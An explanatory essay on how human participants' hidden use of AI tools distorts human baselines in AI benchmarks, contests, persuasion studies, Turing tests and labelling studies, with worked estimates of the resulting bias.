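Codeforces, a website for programming contests, uses a variant of the Elo rating system from chess. In Elo, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Suppose, for simplicity, that every human entrant is rated 1,500 and an AI system's true strength is 2,000. Against unaided people, its expected score is 0.95. If 30% of the entrants secretly use an equally good AI but are still rated 1,500, its expected score falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.81. These results would put its estimated strength at about 1,755.

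If the average stays at 1,500 as the ratings adjust, unaided entrants fall to 1,350, and both the AI users and the AI system settle at 1,850. The system still leads unaided people by 500 points, but it leads the average entrant by only 350 and no longer qualifies for a title that requires 1,900.

The performance needed to win a medal on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, changes in a similar way. In a large contest, roughly the top tenth of teams win a medal, so 200 teams would win one in a contest of 2,000. If 10% of teams, chosen at random, submit solutions from a strong AI agent, a team without AI that would otherwise have come 100th drops to about 290th and misses out on a medal. An AI system that could have won a medal in 2021 might not win one today because solutions from other AI systems won the medals.

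Benchmarks can avoid this drift by using old contests. MLE-Bench Lite is a set of past Kaggle-style competitions, scored mainly by how often an agent would have won any medal. As with old hacking contests, cut-offs from before late 2022 are free of chatbot help, but models may have trained on the solutions. Ratings and cut-offs from recent contests need a date and an estimate of how many entrants used AI, but organisers cannot easily estimate this when people compete from home. Some contests now openly allow AI, as the Metaculus Cup did when an AI system won it in September 2026.

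### Supervised rooms and recorded sessions

Supervised testing is the most reliable way to keep a baseline unaided. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals players must work out themselves. Its researchers tested 486 participants in 90-minute sessions, held three times a week at a test centre in San Francisco. They stopped each attempt after 30 minutes and excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games.

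AI would have been little help to those participants, because the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Supervision will matter more in future rounds. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it, so the human score of 100% does not mean that a typical person solves everything. For each level, the researchers ranked the people who completed it by how few actions they took, and used the action count of the upper-median person (third place among four or five, for example) as the baseline. An AI system's score on a level is the baseline divided by the system's own action count, squared, with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. Squaring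 amplifies errors in the baseline. If AI help had cut the human action counts by 20%, a system's score would be multiplied by 0.8², or 0.64, and 62.7% would become about 40%.

Supervision is affordable when the participants are members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 paid participants $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game solved, so the basic fees came to at least $56,000. The previous version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), paid $115 to $150 for each of 515 sessions, held in a conference room with up to 34 people at a time. Those fees came to between $59,000 and $77,000 before the $5 rewards.

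Experts cost more per hour, and few of them live near the test centre. The physicians in the diagnosis study worked for a total of about 150 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in 2025, their time would cost $22,500, plus travel and a room, which is still practical for a large company. PaperBench would be harder to run at a test centre because its participants spread 48 hours of work over several weeks.

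Studies that don't supervise participants in person usually record them instead. *Game2Player* (2026), a benchmark of computer games, told its 15 participants that the study page would record their video, keyboard and mouse input. It scored people and models with the same program, and people completed 51.8% of the tasks. Attempts lasted at most ten minutes and the game did not pause, so participants had little time to ask a chatbot. A physician taking a test with no time limit has many more chances to ask one.

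Recordings are easy to collect but take a long time to review. At four times normal speed, the physicians' 150 hours would take about 38 hours to watch. Recordings can also fail to capture phone use, and being recorded can change how someone works, as in METR's trial of programmers.

### What researchers should disclose

Readers need to know the conditions under which people were tested, even when the researchers could not control them. In a position paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Wei and colleagues set out a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation. They turned the framework into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), covered 113.

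*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, draws on this work and lists some of the problems. Human samples are often too small, and researchers should use a power calculation to choose the sample size. Some developers claim that a model is "above human average" without defining which humans. People sometimes take a shortened test, which makes their scores less comparable with the model's.

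The standard recommends getting the best performance out of people by giving them enough time, useful resources such as internet access, and money for good results. This conflicts with keeping a baseline free of AI help, because a chatbot is a useful resource and a bonus for high scores gives participants a reason to use one secretly.

STREAM has three items for developers who report a human baseline:

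| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and the time they spent on a typical question |

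Developers should also disclose signs that participants ignored instructions. None of the three items is specifically about AI, which falls under resources. In the sample answer, 15 fictional experts work remotely with unrestricted internet access, "excluding AI assistance tools", but the answer does not describe how the developer enforced the exclusion. A developer who followed this example could earn full credit without telling readers how many experts had used AI.

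In a test for dangerous capabilities, that gap could change a safety decision. In another of STREAM's sample answers, a developer treats a model that scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks as one of several warning signs. The fictional experts average 62%. If a fifth of them had used AI and scored 80%, the rest would average 57.5%. A model that scored 60% would then fall below the expert average, even though it beat the average of the experts who worked without AI. STREAM warns that a human baseline that is too low overstates a model's risk, but AI use can make the baseline too high and understate the risk, which is worse for safety.

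A developer who has no human baseline must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. No human participants take the test in that case, so none can use AI on it, but the threshold's quality depends on the panel's judgement.

Following STREAM alone would improve on common practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. It suggested that developers could close many of them by copying one another's best practices.

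### Unaided experts or experts with current tools

People who want unaided baselines argue that a test should measure human ability and that the result should stay useful for years. STREAM recommends human baselines partly because they change less than comparisons with the latest models, but only unaided baselines have this advantage. People who prefer assisted baselines reply that hardly any professionals now work without software that includes AI. The scores of a doctor barred from looking anything up, or a programmer barred from using a coding assistant, may be a poor guide to what an employer would lose by replacing that person.

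The main studies do not provide the number each side needs. Starace and colleagues measured only assisted researchers, and Nori and colleagues measured only unaided experts.

If the physicians had followed o3's good and bad advice as often as people did in the judgments that Berger and colleagues analysed, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would have scored roughly 40%, twice their unaided score and about half of what o3 scored alone. This estimate could be far off because the people in those studies were making different kinds of decisions, but o3 would still be ahead even if the error were large.

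The choice of baseline matters more when people and AI perform similarly, as they do on GDPval. A model that wins or ties 47.6% of comparisons could be better than unaided professionals but worse than professionals who use AI. As with superforecasters, the best remedy is to randomly assign experts to work with or without AI and report both baselines.

GDPval reports that its 220 public tasks take an expert an average of 404 minutes each, worth $361 at median wages. At that rate, one new set of human deliverables would cost about $79,000, and an unaided set plus an assisted set would cost about $159,000. Grading costs $86 per comparison, which adds about $57,000 per set if three experts judge every task. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate the price of such experienced people. Some of these experts might also refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's programmers did.

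Researchers could save money by measuring unaided experts once, under supervision, and repeating only the assisted baseline as AI tools improve. The unaided baseline is harder to measure, and this plan would let them do it while they can still find professionals willing and able to work without AI. Each assisted score would need a date and a list of the AI tools participants used.

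## Crowd workers as the comparison in persuasion, creativity and imitation studies

Experts are expensive to recruit, so many comparisons between AI and people use crowd workers. Crowd workers also suit claims about ordinary people, for example that a chatbot can change their minds or pass for a person. About a third of crowd workers used ChatGPT on a tedious writing task in 2023, and the tasks in these studies are also mostly writing. Workers' secret AI use reduces an AI system's measured lead in persuasion, but makes it easier for a machine to pass as human.

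### Persuading strangers online

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated online with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

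GPT-4's result without personal information is a rough guide to how persuasive a debater could be by passing on a chatbot's arguments. If 30% of the human opponents did this and were as persuasive as GPT-4 without personal information, averaging the log odds gives GPT-4 with personal information a true advantage of about 97% over unaided people, compared with the measured 81.7%.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, gave human persuaders a stronger reason to try by paying the 50 most persuasive a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. They recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and made some of them quiz takers and others persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned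 the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% for Claude, 35.4% for a person) than for the right one (88.6% and 85.1%).

Schoenegger and colleagues prohibited web search and generative AI and told participants that using them would lead to exclusion. At the end, they asked quiz takers whether they had used such tools. They do not report asking the persuaders, whose messages were the human baseline, and do not say how many people they excluded.

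Few persuaders seem to have pasted in long AI replies, since human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude. If pasted replies were as long as Claude's and the other persuaders wrote ten words, only about 7% of the human chats could have been pasted. But a persuader could have asked a chatbot for one useful fact and typed it in a few words.

Quiz takers could also distort the result by looking up answers. Someone who looked up every answer would agree with the persuader only when the persuader was right, about 50% of the time whether the persuader was a person or Claude. If a fifth of quiz takers did this, Claude's lead among the others would be 9.5 points instead of the measured 7.6. The quiz included questions about future events partly because nobody can look up the answers. Leaving out those questions changed the lead only from 7.6 to 7.8 points,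 so there is no sign that look-ups were common.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited new quiz takers but reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment. On question types used in both experiments, compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reusing earlier results prevents new AI use from affecting the human baseline, but it gives up the random assignment that made the first comparison reliable.

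### Debaters and canvassers

The largest persuasion study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with both crowd workers and professionals across four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The table gives changes in agreement in percentage points.

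| Human persuaders | Number | Change compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 Prolific workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for AI coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

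AI beat every group of professionals and crowd workers, and its lead was largest over random workers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, conversations with AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and conversations with professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

The professionals and the anonymous workers used the same online chat page with the same precautions, although professionals may be easier to supervise. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The main paper does not report how many people, if any, were excluded for using AI.

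A persuader could still have read a chatbot's answer on another screen and retyped it. One of the experiments came close to testing this. Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, roughly 50 words every 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. A coached debater who retyped AI text would therefore probably have done no better than one who worked alone.

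Random crowd workers had more to gain from using AI, since they changed opinions by 4.7 points and the slowed-down AI changed them by about 9.7. If 30% of the workers had retyped AI messages as persuasive as the slowed-down AI's, the others would have averaged 2.6 points, and AI's lead over unaided workers would have been 10.3 points instead of 8.2.

AI use on that scale would probably have shown up in the results. Some workers would have been about seven points more persuasive than the rest, so the standard deviation between persuaders would have been about 3.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that standard deviation at 0.7 points when they pooled the groups. A few workers could still have used AI unnoticed, and a worker's own chatbot may be less persuasive than one that researchers have prompted carefully.

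Participants who can't paste text during a chat can still prepare with a chatbot beforehand. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours to research the issues, and the canvassers had a week's notice. In two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Their score is unaided only in that they had no AI during the conversation.

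The ban on pasting may also have made the human score too low. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it could have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. Speed and length mattered a great deal, and unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The study shows that AI beats people who type every message live, but its lead over campaign staff with prepared text could be smaller.

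*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and people, and results varied widely between studies. Interactive conversations were more persuasive than single messages, and models based on GPT-4 did better than Claude 3 models. If human writers secretly used AI, that would also narrow any measured difference. But weaker models and single messages are simpler explanations, and the pooled results do not show how much each factor contributed.

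### Passing for human

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator chats for five minutes with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI, then decides which is human. The AI wins if the interrogator chooses it.

Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 Prolific workers, who also served as the human witnesses. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games. They prompted some of the models to act like a shy 19-year-old who is into internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine.

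| Machine | Win rate against students | Win rate against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

In a Turing test, a human witness who uses a chatbot to reply raises the machine's win rate, because the interrogator is then choosing between two AI systems. If the witness copies replies from the same model with the same prompt, the machine should win half the time. If the witness uses an ordinary chatbot that sounds like a chatbot, a machine that imitates a person well will win much more often.

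GPT-4o without a persona won 9 of its 54 games against students, which is odds of 1 to 5. LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108, which is odds of about 5 to 6. If odds combine as they do in Elo ratings, LLaMa would beat a witness who relayed GPT-4o's replies about 81% of the time.

Every machine did better against Prolific workers than against students. Careless interrogators could explain some of this, since guessing moves every win rate towards 50%, but not why LLaMa with a persona won less than 50% of the time against students and 65% against Prolific workers. AI use by the Prolific witnesses could explain that difference, but to explain all of it, about 55% of them would have had to pass on replies like GPT-4o's. Jones and Bergen suggest instead that students could use shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots, to recognise one another.

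Chatbot use on that scale is unlikely in this game. The interface blocked pasting and limited messages to 300 characters, and a typical game had eight messages in just over four minutes, so a witness had little time to copy a question into a chatbot and retype the answer. If 30% of Prolific witnesses had done so, correcting for it would lower LLaMa's win rate from 65% to about 56% and GPT-4.5's from 76% to about 69%, and GPT-4.5 would still seem human more often than the real people did.

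AI use by human witnesses is a larger problem when a machine passes simply because judges cannot tell it from a person. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finland, judges gave 36 final verdicts, of which 17 were correct, 16 wrong and three undecided. The model passed because their accuracy was statistically no better than chance. Witnesses who answered through chatbots would push the results towards chance and make a pass more likely.

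A small sample also makes this standard easier to meet. The test measured success as the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. The result was 0.03, but with only 36 games, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right much more often than wrong.

### Ideas and labels

Creativity tests are among the earliest comparisons between chatbots and crowd workers. In a study by Hubert and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Prolific workers, but the study had no check for AI use. Its noun-listing task would be easy to repeat with an uncontaminated baseline because software does the scoring. Researchers could rescore lists that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compare them with lists from today's models.

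Old answers have other weaknesses. The people who gave them may differ from today's participants in age, pay or motivation, and a model may have seen published answers in training, as with old contests. For a fair comparison, those people would also need to have had the same instructions and enough time.

In labelling studies, the effect of AI use depends on who used it. Gilardi and colleagues scored both ChatGPT and crowd workers against labels from trained annotators. If 30% of the crowd workers' labels had come from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's lead over unaided workers would have been about 36 points instead of the reported 25.

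AI use by the trained annotators would have the opposite effect. Suppose ChatGPT and the crowd workers each match an answer key written without AI 60% of the time, and match each other half the time. If ChatGPT wrote 40% of the key, it would score 76% and the crowd workers 56%, even though the two are equally accurate against the unaided key. A researcher repeating the comparison today should supervise the few people who write the key before spending money on monitoring the crowd.

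### People alone, AI alone and people with AI

Researchers can measure the effect of AI help directly by testing people with and without it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The main study recruited 650 Prolific workers and paid them $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Each model also answered the same questions 50 times on its own.

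The table shows the percentage of correct answers. People who had a chatbot could use it immediately, and the models answering alone could explain their reasoning freely. "People alone" has two columns because different workers were assigned to each model.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone (Llama group) | People with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
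| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High school maths | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

Secret AI use could raise a human baseline and so shrink the AI's measured lead. On high school maths, GPT-4o alone beat unaided people by 44 points. If 30% of a supposedly unaided group had used it as the assisted workers did, the measured lead would be 35 points. If that 30% had instead pasted in each question and copied the answer, the lead would be 31 points.

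The moral scenarios show two other possible effects of AI use. GPT-4o scored about the same as people working alone but seven points below people who used it, so a contaminated baseline could make it look worse than unaided people. Llama scored much lower than people, and those who used it scored seven points below those who worked alone. Neither difference between assisted and unaided people was statistically significant.

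A model's score when it works alone is a poor predictor of how well people do with its help. GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only nine. Many workers asked a vague or incomplete version of the question, and only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person asking almost the exact question and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues had disabled copying of the question text, but someone secretly using a chatbot could photograph the screen and would then probably score closer to the model alone.

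Half of the workers answered each question alone before they could use the chatbot on it, which shows how AI changed the same person's answers. After talking to the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Researchers can collect both an unaided and an assisted baseline from the same participants this way, as long as the first answers really are unaided.

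Chang and colleagues repeatedly had workers confirm that they would not use outside tools and warned them that doing so could affect their pay. They also compared two pilot studies, one with a bonus for correct answers and one without, to see whether the bonus encouraged cheating. Scores were only three points higher with the bonus, and the researchers saw no sign of outside help. But this comparison cannot detect people who would have used a chatbot with or without a bonus. None of the rules for excluding workers from the analysis concerned AI use.

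The scores limit how much cheating there could have been. On college maths, people alone averaged about 34% across the two groups, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Even if all the other answers were guesses, no more than about 19% could have come from a chatbot as good as GPT-4o. The limit is much looser on elementary maths, where people alone scored about 80% and a high score is not a sign of outside help.
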